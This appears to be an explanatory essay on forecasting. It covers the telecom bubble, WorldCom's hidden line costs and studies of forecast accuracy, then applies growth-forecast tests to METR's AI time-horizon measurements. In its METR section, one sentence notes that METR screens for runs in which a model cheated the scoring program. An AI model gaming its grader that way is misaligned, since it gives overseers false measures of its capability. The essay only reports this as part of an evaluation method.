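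Some newcomers also depended on a price that regulators and rivals could change. When two phone companies exchange calls, the one that sends more calls pays the other. Internet access firms received calls from their customers' modems and made none, so they collected these payments without owing any. Hundt writes that the Bells had set this price far above cost, which in effect subsidised Internet access, and that they later lowered it. A business plan that assumed the old price would last could fail even if the number of Internet users grew as expected.

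The FCC did better with mobile phones. In an auction that closed in March 1995, 18 bidders paid $7 billion for 99 licences to use radio frequencies. The FCC limited how much spectrum one company could buy in any area, so that at least five companies would compete there. It predicted that they could not keep prices high. Hundt says this prediction "proved valid". He is judging his own agency's work, but companies did start selling bundles of minutes that customers could use to call anywhere, which ended long distance as a separate service.

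Two differences probably helped. A mobile company could reach its customers through its own radio network, while many competitive local carriers had to lease lines from the company they were competing with. Bidders for mobile licences could also tell roughly how many competitors to expect from the number of licences, while no such limit applied to fibre between cities.

Mobile phones also upset the forecast behind the Act. Lawmakers expected local, long-distance and cable companies to enter one another's markets, but Jamison argues that long distance was a separate market only because of old regulations. Once those regulations were gone, companies merged and became wireless and broadband providers. Customers gained alternatives to the local phone line, but few of these alternatives came from the kinds of company Congress had tried to help.

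### Gilder and the case for the new carriers

Many investors backed the new carriers because they expected bandwidth to stay scarce. If traffic grew faster than companies could build networks, network owners could charge high prices for years. Beresford and colleagues describe how analysts in 1999 expected Internet use to increase demand for capacity and favoured companies that could sell high-bandwidth services from end to end.

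George Gilder, a technology writer with an influential investment newsletter, made a similar recommendation from the opposite assumption. He argued that bandwidth would become so abundant that people could waste it, just as cheap chips had let them waste computing power. He expected the winners to be companies that built for this abundance, including new carriers such as Global Crossing.

Gilder was largely right about the technology, since equipment makers multiplied the capacity of a fibre several hundredfold within a few years. But when a product becomes almost free, its users gain, while its sellers gain only if volume grows faster than the price falls or if they have something rivals can't copy. The new carriers sold much the same service on much the same routes. The optimists who expected scarcity were right that scarce bandwidth would have been profitable, but bandwidth did not stay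 scarce.

Carriers also believed that the first company to build would win. Michael Powell, the FCC's chairman during the crash, told the Senate Commerce Committee that companies had borrowed staggering amounts "to win the race, to stay ahead of the expected demand". Building first helps if customers find it hard to switch, or if the first company takes something its rivals need, such as the only practical route for a cable. But a business that wanted a circuit from New York to Los Angeles could choose among several sellers. A carrier that waited could also buy better equipment, so an early builder could have higher costs than a late one.

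In *Bytes and bits*, Odlyzko writes that one of the boom's most destructive myths was "Internet time", the idea that everything now happened much faster than before. Another was "build it and they will come", a belief he and Coffman had tested on university networks.

### Metcalfe's law

The idea that size would bring profit had a formula behind it. Metcalfe's law, named after Robert Metcalfe, one of the inventors of Ethernet, holds that a network's value grows as the square of its number of users. A network of *n* users contains

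n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs. Ten users make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the connections. If each connection is worth the same and the cost of serving users rises only in proportion to their number, any network that grows large enough will eventually be worth more than it cost. Early losses then look like a sensible price for growth.

Odlyzko, with Bob Briscoe and Benjamin Tilly, argued in 2006 that the mistake lies in treating all connections as equally valuable. Most people care a lot about a few contacts and hardly at all about millions of strangers. Suppose that a user's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The total value to that user is then

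1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n

and the value of the whole network is roughly proportional to n ln n. When such a network grows from one million users to two million, its value rises by a factor of 2.1, while Metcalfe's law gives a factor of 4.

They also noted that large Internet carriers have often refused to exchange data with small ones unless the small ones paid. If Metcalfe's law held, even a large network would gain a lot by connecting to a small one, and two networks of equal size would double their combined value by connecting. Metcalfe replied in 2013 that Facebook's revenue had grown roughly as the square of its number of users. One successful company can't establish a general law, but his example suggests that the n ln n rule isn't universal either.

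The bigger problem for an investor is that neither formula accounts for what a company can charge. Coffman and Odlyzko give figures for American mobile phones, one of the most successful parts of the industry. Between 1985 and 2000, the number of subscribers rose 485-fold, from 200,000 to 97 million, while revenue rose 140-fold, from $352 million to $49 billion. If revenue had followed the square of the number of subscribers, it would have risen about 235,000-fold. This is not a clean test of Metcalfe's law, because the first mobile subscribers could already call every ordinary telephone, but revenue did not even keep up with the number of subscribers.

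### Why growing traffic did not bring profit

According to Coffman and Odlyzko, the American telephone industry, including mobile phones and companies' private data lines, took in around $300 billion in 2000, while Internet connections brought in less than $25 billion. Home users paid about $15 billion of the Internet total (60 million customers at $20 a month, both slight overestimates), and businesses paid considerably less.

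WorldCom's Internet revenue from business customers rose 56%, from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $2.5 billion in 2000. But if O'Dell's rates for UUNET (traffic doubling and capacity growing eightfold each year) also applied to its business customers, WorldCom's revenue per unit of traffic fell 22% in that year, and its revenue per unit of capacity fell 80%.

In *Who's to blame for the telecom meltdown?*, a CNN column by Lashinsky (2002), Odlyzko said that demand and traffic were still growing but technology kept improving, "so it's hard to get new revenues". Better technology lowered the cost of carrying data, and competition forced carriers to pass the savings on to customers. A carrier that didn't cut its prices would lose customers, because one company's bandwidth was as good as another's. Losing them would hardly reduce its costs, because it had already spent most of the money on cables and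 equipment.

The table shows a hypothetical carrier that starts with $200 million in revenue and expects its traffic to grow eightfold over the next year. Prices fall by 70%, about the rate on the main long-distance routes. The carrier's running costs stay the same however much traffic it carries.

| | First year | Second year, forecast | Second year, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (first year = 1) | 1 | 8 | 2 |
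| Price per unit (first year = 1) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Revenue | $200 million | $480 million | $120 million |
| Running costs | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Interest on debt | $80 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Left over | $20 million | $300 million | −$60 million |

The carrier has doubled its traffic but can't pay its lenders, because it needed traffic to triple just to break even. Without the debt, it would have had $20 million left over in the second year. Many networks could likewise cover their running costs without the debt, so they stayed in service after their owners went bankrupt. That was good for customers but hard on carriers still paying interest. Sidak warned that a reorganised WorldCom, freed from its debts, could undercut rivals that were at least as efficient.

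Debt pushed prices down further. Powell told the Senate Commerce Committee that when carriers saw demand falling short, they raced to win market share to pay their debts. Each carrier had a good reason to cut its prices, but when they all did, revenue fell across the industry and the debts became harder to pay.

### How finance made the errors worse

A carrier that overestimates demand can stop building, but it can't easily cancel payments it has already promised to make. WorldCom's engineers worried that they wouldn't have enough capacity for what the sales staff might sell, so the company signed long-term, fixed-rate leases on other carriers' lines and joined a group building an expensive undersea cable. Beresford and colleagues found that by mid-2000 traffic had fallen short of expectations and WorldCom was struggling to contain the cost. Ending the leases early would have meant heavy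 penalties, so it kept paying for lines it barely used while competition forced down its own prices.

In June 2002, Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's chief financial officer, wrote that management had expected demand to keep growing "8 times" a year and had leased large amounts of capacity "under the theory that revenue would follow". He was defending his accounting, so he had a reason to make the leases sound like an honest mistake. But his explanation fits the evidence that the company was expanding at close to that rate.

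Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel took on some of their customers' risk by lending them money to buy equipment. If Lucent lent a new carrier $100 million to buy its equipment, it could report the sale at once but would be repaid only if the carrier succeeded. If the carrier failed, Lucent lost both a customer and the money it had lent. The equipment makers' own loans therefore funded part of the rising sales that some investors treated as evidence of demand.

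In 1998, Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of purchases by Winstar, a competitive local carrier that connected offices by radio. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. A federal appeals court later upheld findings that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need, which helped Lucent meet its sales targets.

Capacity swaps could also make demand look stronger than it was. Suppose two carriers each sell the other $100 million of capacity for 20 years. If both report the sale as immediate revenue but spread the cost of the purchase over 20 years, each shows $100 million of revenue and $5 million of expense in the first year. This adds $95 million to each carrier's reported profit, though neither has gained any cash or a new customer. Carriers also had honest reasons to swap capacity, but this accounting could mislead investors. In 2004 Qwest paid $250 million to settle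 charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had inflated its growth, partly by presenting one-off sales of capacity and equipment as recurring revenue.

Some people saw the financial danger early. When WorldCom offered $36.5 billion for MCI in 1997, nearly double what MCI had been worth a few months before, the Economic Policy Institute warned that the merged company would carry much more debt and probably wouldn't earn enough to justify the price. It reached that conclusion without estimating Internet traffic. By 2002 WorldCom had more than $30 billion of rated debt, and the *Second Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (2003) criticised the company's lack of debt planning.

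### How WorldCom hid its costs

WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the money it spent to carry calls and data, much of which went to other companies. Investors watched these costs as a share of revenue. WorldCom reported a steady 42%, but Beresford and colleagues found the true figure was usually above 50%. Its rival Sprint reported an average of more than 49%. From the second quarter of 1999 to the first quarter of 2002, WorldCom improperly reduced its reported line costs by more than $7 billion, which raised its reported pre-tax income by the same amount.

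In 1999 and 2000 WorldCom did this mainly with accruals, the sums a company records in advance for bills it expects to pay. If a bill turns out smaller than expected, the company can release the surplus, which lowers its reported costs. WorldCom released about $3.3 billion. It released some of this without checking whether there was any surplus, and took some from accruals meant for something else.

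By the end of 2000, WorldCom had few reserves left to release. In July 2000, Tony Minert, an accounting manager, had suggested treating the company's unused capacity as a kind of inventory and recording its cost only when it earned revenue. His superiors told him that accounting rules did not allow it. A cable's owner can spread its cost over the years it will carry traffic, but a monthly lease payment buys the use of a line only for that month, so an unused month can't be sold later.

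Senior managers then demanded that line costs return to their reported level of early 2000. Staff worked out that this would mean cutting $2.2 billion a year, and some regarded the plan as "pure fantasy". On 17 April 2001 line costs were still projected to be about 50% of first-quarter revenue. Nine days later WorldCom announced 42%, largely because it had moved $544 million of line costs into its asset accounts. Recording a $500 million cost as an asset with a ten-year life, for example, cuts the first year's reported expense to $50 million. WorldCom moved about $3.5 billion this way over five quarters.

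The unused capacity explains only part of the fraud. The company made about a quarter of the improper reductions before the second half of 2000, when managers were only beginning to recognise the capacity problem. Ebbers, the chief executive, had promised investors double-digit growth, and the company was already using false entries to meet its targets. The failed demand forecast made the existing gap between results and targets much larger.

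False accounts also misled people trying to forecast what would happen to WorldCom. In February 2002 Ebbers told analysts that bankruptcy was "not a concern". On 3 May, less than twelve weeks before WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, Lashinsky thought its finances looked bleak but still wrote that nobody was suggesting it was on the brink of bankruptcy.

### Competing explanations of the crash

Critics of regulation blamed the 1996 Act for the meltdown. McCain told the Senate Commerce Committee that the Act had not lived up to its promises, and cited experts who saw it as the root cause. Senator Sam Brownback answered that the Act had promised companies a chance to compete, not a profit. The Act clearly helps explain why so many competitive local carriers started up and then failed. It explains much less about the surplus of fibre between cities, because it did not regulate long-distance backbones,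 and American law can't explain why companies overbuilt undersea and foreign networks.

Sidak, a strong critic of the FCC, argued that the rules on leasing gave both the Bells and the newcomers reasons to build too little. But he recognised that the industry had ended up with too much capacity, and he thought unrealistic forecasts of demand might explain some of the investment better than regulation did.

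False traffic figures explain the fibre surplus better, but they can't explain everything either. Global Crossing assumed roughly the right growth rate and still went bankrupt. Revenue can fall while traffic doubles, as the example of the invented carrier shows, so a carrier that forecast traffic correctly also had to forecast prices correctly.

Sidak also gives a large role to technical progress, which let capacity outrun even rapid growth in demand. Carriers lost money because costs fell while many of them were competing to sell the same service, and because they had borrowed against the old prices. A single company that owned all the fibre could have kept much of the saving as profit. Couper and colleagues similarly argue that the boom and bust make sense only when the technological and regulatory changes are considered together.

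Fraud came too late to be the main cause. WorldCom's shares had collapsed before its scandal broke, and AT&T and Sprint had also lost at least 75% of their share price since January 2000. Thornburgh concluded that WorldCom's staff had broken the law to hide the gap between its results and what Wall Street expected, so the gap came first. But the fraud probably made the losses worse. If WorldCom had reported its true line costs in 2000, lenders and rivals would have had a much earlier warning that the largest Internet carrier was paying for capacity it could not sell.

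## Which kinds of forecast held up

The table below scores 42 forecasts from the boom and the decades around it. A forecast that gave an amount or a growth rate holds up if the outcome was within a factor of two. A forecast that gave a date holds up if the error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. The 30% rule comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Any other forecast holds up if what it predicted happened. Hedges such as "could" make no difference, and a forecast that made two claims counts under both.

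| Kind of forecast | Held up | Failed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical performance and cost | Bandwidth would become abundant (Gilder); prices on the main US routes had little further to fall (2002); phone calls would not swamp the Internet (1998) | Eight colours per fibre would be enough (1995); three separate warnings of a capacity or fibre shortage | 3 of 7 |
| Growth of established services | Modems (about 1970); mobile subscribers (1993); double-digit mobile growth (1995); traffic on each kind of network (1998); Global Crossing's yearly doubling | Internet traffic doubling every 100 days (1997); yearly doubling until 2010 (2001) | 5 of 7 |
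| Direction of change | People would want portable phones (1945); they would watch films on demand (early 1990s); long-distance prices would fall (1996); data would overtake voice (1998) | Local phone and cable prices would fall (1996); streaming would not dominate (2001) | 4 of 6 |
| Timing | Data would overtake voice around 2002 (1998); most programmes would stay on ordinary television for ten years | Portable phones "soon" (1945); films on demand (early 1990s); $10 billion a year from wireless data by 2000 (1994); data networks would match voice capacity in 2000 (1998); fibre use back to normal in two years (2001) | 2 of 7 |
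| New services and particular uses | Video would travel mainly as files | Video calls; ISDN; ATM; Iridium; 900,000 mobile subscribers by 2000 (1981); under a million by 1990 (1984) | 1 of 7 |
| Industry structure and profit | Competition would keep mobile prices down (1995); mobile licences were worth far more than they cost (McCaw); WorldCom would not earn back the price of MCI (1997) | Lasting competition in local service (1996); the new carriers would win (Gilder); the first to build would win; rivals could not follow Global Crossing under the sea; bankruptcy was "not a concern" (WorldCom, 2002) | 3 of 8 |

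Forecasts about established services did best, and forecasts about new ones did worst. The technical forecasts did worse than one might expect, but all four that failed underestimated how much engineers would get out of a fibre. The score for direction somewhat overstates how well those forecasts did, because a forecast with no deadline, such as films on demand, never quite fails while it could still come true. Such a forecast is of little use to an investor whose loan falls due before it does.

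The scores also depend on the scoring rule. A factor of two is generous, since a carrier that builds for twice the traffic it gets leaves half its network idle. The 1993 mobile forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, so it would fail under a limit of 1.5. The FCC's forecast of double-digit mobile growth was so loose that it could hardly have failed.

Famous failures probably make the forecasting record look worse than it was. Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions and 70 come true, but writers retell half the failures and a tenth of the successes. A reader then finds 15 failures and 7 successes, a success rate of 32% instead of 70%. Hindsight also affects which forecasts seem worth scoring and which category they go in.

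The record also depends heavily on one pair of forecasters. Eight of the 42 forecasts come from Coffman and Odlyzko or from Odlyzko alone, and six of those held up. Without those eight, the number that held up falls from 18 of 42 to 12 of 34, and every remaining forecast in the timing row fails. With so few forecasts in each row, the gap between 5 of 7 and 3 of 7 could easily be chance. The gap between 5 of 7 and 1 of 7 is harder to dismiss as chance, but it needs support from studies that chose their forecasts more systematically.

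### Larger studies of technology forecasts

Scoring every forecast on an old list avoids the bias of picking only famous failures. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) evaluates 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had in 1967 called "very likely" by the end of the century. Eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of all the forecasts were accurate, compared with about 80% of those about computers and communications.

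Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concluded that the pair were hugely overconfident. He added that nobody had polled other experts on the same list in 1967, so it is hard to know whether 45% was good or bad for its time.

One of the four best-rated forecasts was Kahn and Wiener's prediction of cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, perhaps using "light pipes". Global Crossing and WorldCom built such networks and went bankrupt in 2002, the year Albright's paper came out. The forecast was excellent, but it would not have helped anyone choose telecom shares.

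Fye and colleagues checked forecasts that named a year for a technical event. They counted a forecast as successful if the date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, which allows a year and a half for a five-year forecast and six years for a twenty-year one. By this rule, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those eleven or more years ahead did, despite their larger margins. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

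Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. In the telecom record, four of the five mistimed forecasts were too early. People in a boom may be unusually impatient, or writers may remember forecasts that were too early better than those that were too late.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much more encouraging result. It assesses 81 statements about the military technology of 2020, taken from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four judging each statement. The average score was 0.76. Statements about technologies that gather or process information averaged 0.87, while those about technologies with mainly physical effects, such as guns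 and armour, averaged 0.65, the same pattern that Albright found.

The gap between 0.76 and 14% arises largely because the studies defined success differently. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as a success if, by 2020, someone anywhere had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. A technology that arrived ten years early still counted. By that standard Iridium and ISDN were successes, because both worked and were on sale. Fye and colleagues required the forecast year to be roughly right. An investor needs customers as well as the right year, so even this stricter standard is too lenient for judging a business plan.

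Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess and removed the forecasters' caveats from the rest. A deeper problem, which they acknowledged, is that they scored only the predictions forecasters had made and ignored important technologies that nobody had predicted, so a list of forecasts from 1990 that never mentioned the web could score very well. The telecom table has the same problem.

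Mullins, who had worked with Fye on the 2013 study, set out in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) to check at least 400 long-range forecasts and compare them by method, time frame and subject. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned the work, found the results "difficult to learn from", as it had those of the earlier studies.

An older study also suggests that technical forecasts hold up better than forecasts about people. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions from that period had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Experts in a field did no better than anyone else.

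### How forecast errors grow with time

Established trends are easier to forecast because past growth carries some information about future growth. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much, using the costs of technologies from transistors to beer. In their model the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift. If *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, then

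*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

where the drift μ is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. A drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10% a year. Shocks accumulate. If the price is unexpectedly high this year, the model does not expect it to drop back to the old trend line, and the forecast for every later year starts from the higher price.

To forecast τ years ahead, a forecaster takes the current value and adds τ times the average yearly change over the last *m* years. Measured in units of *K*, the expected squared error is

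E[(error / *K*)²] = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks, and would be there even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/*m* comes from error in estimating the drift, which affects the forecast more the further ahead it extends. The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate *K* as well, and is close to 1 when the record is long.

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17, so the central forecast is

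0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15 per watt.

The expected squared error is 32/30 × (17 + 17²/33) ≈ 27.5. Multiplying its square root, 5.2, by 0.15 gives a typical error of 0.79 in the logarithm. That is a factor of 2.2 in either direction, or a range of $0.07 to $0.33. With only five yearly changes and the same drift and *K*, the factor would be 6.3, so a longer record greatly reduces the error if the process generating it stays the same.

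Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, each from a past date, using only the data available by then and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of faster or slower progress tend to cluster. When they allow for this, the typical error for solar modules in 2030 rises to a factor of 2.8, and the chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5%. They had excluded 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs were not clearly falling, which a forecaster at the start of a record could not always have known.

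The same model, applied to the four yearly changes in American backbone traffic between 1990 and 1994, forecasts 66 terabytes a month for December 1996, with a typical error of about 20%. Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate for that month is 1,500. Growth was steady in the first four years, and nothing in that data indicated the spurt that followed. A forecaster who then used only the two years of the spurt would have expected nearly 13 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, when the real figure was 20,000 to 35,000.

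### Did traffic forecasts improve after the boom?

A decade after the crash, the industry's standard traffic forecasts came from Cisco, a maker of network equipment. Cisco (2012) estimated that the world's mobile networks had carried 0.597 exabytes a month in 2011 (an exabyte is a million terabytes). It forecast that this would grow 18-fold, or 78% a year, to 10.8 exabytes a month in 2016. Cisco (2017) put the actual 2016 figure at 7.2 exabytes a month, so the forecast was 50% too high.

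This forecast was far more accurate than the 100-day claim, which overstated three years of growth almost 250-fold. The size of its error depends on which estimate of actual traffic is used. Ericsson (2017), another equipment maker, estimated 8.8 exabytes for 2016, which would make the forecast 23% too high. Cisco later lowered its own figure to 6.7 exabytes, according to Mobilise's *Cisco VNI Report* (2019), which would make the forecast 61% too high.

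The mistake was mostly in the starting point. Slides by Pepper (2012), a Cisco vice president, show a forecast of 1.3 exabytes a month for 2012. Pepper (2013), in *Cisco Visual Networking Index (VNI) Global Mobile Data Traffic Forecast Update*, put the actual figure at 0.885. The forecast was therefore 47% too high after one year and 50% too high after five, so growth in between was almost exactly what Cisco had expected. Cisco's 2017 release also implies that traffic in 2011 had been about 400 petabytes a month, a third less than Cisco had thought, and traffic did grow 18-fold from that base.

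Cisco corrected its error quickly. In February 2013 it cut its forecast for 2016 to 7.4 exabytes and forecast 11.2 for 2017. The later figures were 7.2 and 11.5. The error was easy to spot because Cisco published a new forecast every year, with a number for each year ahead, whereas WorldCom's claim had no such schedule.

Cisco did much worse on how the data would travel. It expected phones and tablets to send 22% of their traffic over Wi-Fi and other fixed connections in 2016, but the actual share was 60%. It forecast total traffic of 13.9 exabytes a month across mobile and fixed connections, and the devices used 17.9, though Cisco may not have defined the categories in quite the same way in both years. Mobile operators carried less traffic than Cisco had forecast even though the total was higher, and the error in mobile traffic mattered more to a company deciding how many radio masts to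 build.

One good series of forecasts doesn't prove that the whole industry learned to forecast. Mobile data in 2012 was also easier to forecast than the Internet in 1997, because it had already grown rapidly for several years and no comparable spurt followed.

### Five tests for a growth forecast

Each of these questions would have exposed an expensive error in the telecom record. They test how well supported a forecast is, not whether it will come true. For example, a 1994 prediction that traffic would grow almost tenfold a year for two years would have been correct, even though it would have done badly on these questions.

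1. What does the number measure, and who measured it? UUNET's executives talked about the capacity of one network, and their listeners heard the traffic of the whole Internet. Cisco measured the right thing but seems to have started about 50% too high. The best evidence is a series that an outsider can check, with the same definition throughout. If two measurements of the present differ by 20%, as Cisco's and Ericsson's did for 2016, a forecast can't sensibly claim to be more precise than that.

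2. Does the data window contain a spurt? If it does, the forecaster should calculate the growth rate with and without it. The mistake is much older than the Internet. Odlyzko quotes a story that Edward Watkin told in 1868 about the British railway boom of the 1840s. A man sent to estimate a new line's traffic counted the sheep at a Wiltshire fair on the day of the fair, assumed as many for every day of the year, and then doubled or trebled the result for "development". He concluded that sheep alone would earn the line 15%. Watkin told this more than twenty years afterwards, so he may have improved it.

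3. What total does the rate imply at the horizon? Converting it into an amount per person usually makes it easier to judge. The 100-day claim implied an impossible amount of data for each American user. Cisco's 10.8 exabytes came to about 1.5 gigabytes a month for each person on Earth, or less than two hours of video at the quality of digital cable television. That was plausible, and a forecast can pass this test and still be 50% too high. The test catches only large errors, but those were the ones that ruined carriers.

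4. Which conversions does the forecast assume? Capacity has to turn into use, use into revenue and revenue into profit, and each step can fail separately. Global Crossing would have passed the first three tests, but its revenue forecast depended on rivals being unable to build. A forecaster should give a separate number for each step, with evidence for it. The scores suggest trusting these numbers less the further they get from the technology.

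5. Who gains if people believe it? WorldCom had shares to support, Level 3 had fibre to sell, and managers at other carriers had budgets to defend. Someone with nothing to gain may also find it easier to speak up. Odlyzko's slides quote a popular explanation of the bubble, that "those in positions to notice were paid a lot not to notice". But an interest is only a reason to check the other four answers more carefully. Craig McCaw stood to make a fortune if banks believed that mobile licences were cheap, and they were.

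## Forecasts of AI capability

Most forecasts of AI capability extend a measured trend, so the five tests for a growth forecast apply to them. Forecasters most often extend the trend in time horizon, a measure introduced in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. It measures difficulty and has little to do with how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

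### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The version it introduced in January (METR, 2026) has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a clear goal, so that a program can score the result.

METR then times people on the tasks by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each one as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these contractors know nothing about the project beforehand, so an expert doing similar work in a familiar job would probably be quicker. For the longest tasks, METR relies mainly on estimates, and it has measured human times for only five of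 the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Next, the model attempts every task six times, and METR looks for runs in which it cheated the scoring program. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two points give a β of about 0.8, and the curve then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance on an eight-hour task. The curve is an average over very different tasks. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results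 on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
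| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first three rows come from METR's January release. *METR Benchmarking* reports the Opus 4.5 figure from METR's later data file, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May.

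This series does well on the first test, which is whether it's clear what a number measures and who measured it. METR doesn't sell AI models, and it publishes its data and code. But the definition has changed. With the January task set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means a 26% higher growth rate.

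METR's figures for how long tasks take people are another weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Most such errors affect the horizons of old and new models alike and leave the trend unchanged. But if METR gave its harder tasks to better professionals, that could distort the doubling time too.

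### What the trend implies for 2030

Suppose a forecaster starts with the 4.9 hours of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and extends the trend by five years, or 1,826 days. With a doubling time of *d* days, the horizon in November 2030 is

4.9 × 2^(1826/d) hours.

METR's January release gives three doubling times, depending on where the data begin. The last column assumes 2,000 working hours in a year.

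| Data used | Doubling time | Growth factor in one year | Horizon in November 2030 | In working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 | 3,100 hours | 1.6 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 | 77,000 hours | 38 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 | 7.4 million hours | 3,700 |

The highest forecast is over 2,300 times the lowest, and both come from the same organisation's measurements. Even with the window fixed at 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the horizon in 2030 between 6 and 340 working years. The starting value matters much less. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a difference of 3.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that shifts the date of any milestone by about 16 months.

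The third test ruled out the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days, because that implied more data than people's modems could receive. It can't rule out a total of 3,700 working years, absurd as that sounds, because no such limit applies to the length of a task. But working time may stop being a meaningful measure for tasks that long. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, argues that most long projects are partly like this. Debugging one fault is hard to divide among people, but a month's software project splits fairly well, and a project that needs years of work nearly always should be split.

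If projects could be split perfectly into smaller tasks, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, and the difference between 38 and 3,700 working years would hardly matter. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead. Either way, a forecast of the horizon in 2030 involves tasks that nobody has timed and that METR may never be able to set.

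### A spurt or a new rate?

The second test, whether the data window contains a spurt, matters most here because the growth rate since 2024 is more than twice the long-run rate. American backbone traffic grew nearly tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, then went back to doubling each year. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that AI time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year and forecasts a similar slowdown from 2026 or 2027, because companies have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well.

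Some of the expansion of reinforcement learning can happen only once. If a company raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its training compute to 50%, that stage grows 50-fold even with a fixed budget. After that, its share can at most double, and any further growth has to come from a larger budget or better methods.

Some of the acceleration may also come from the way METR converts human time into difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and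 Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which raises the growth rate in both of METR's shorter windows.

A forecaster can avoid this by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon of about an hour was already past 30 minutes. A year later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, which implies a doubling every 102 days. The interval for Opus 4.6 alone is consistent with doubling times from 60 to 152 days, and the Sonnet figure is uncertain too, but growth seems to have stayed well above the long-run rate after horizons passed 30 minutes.

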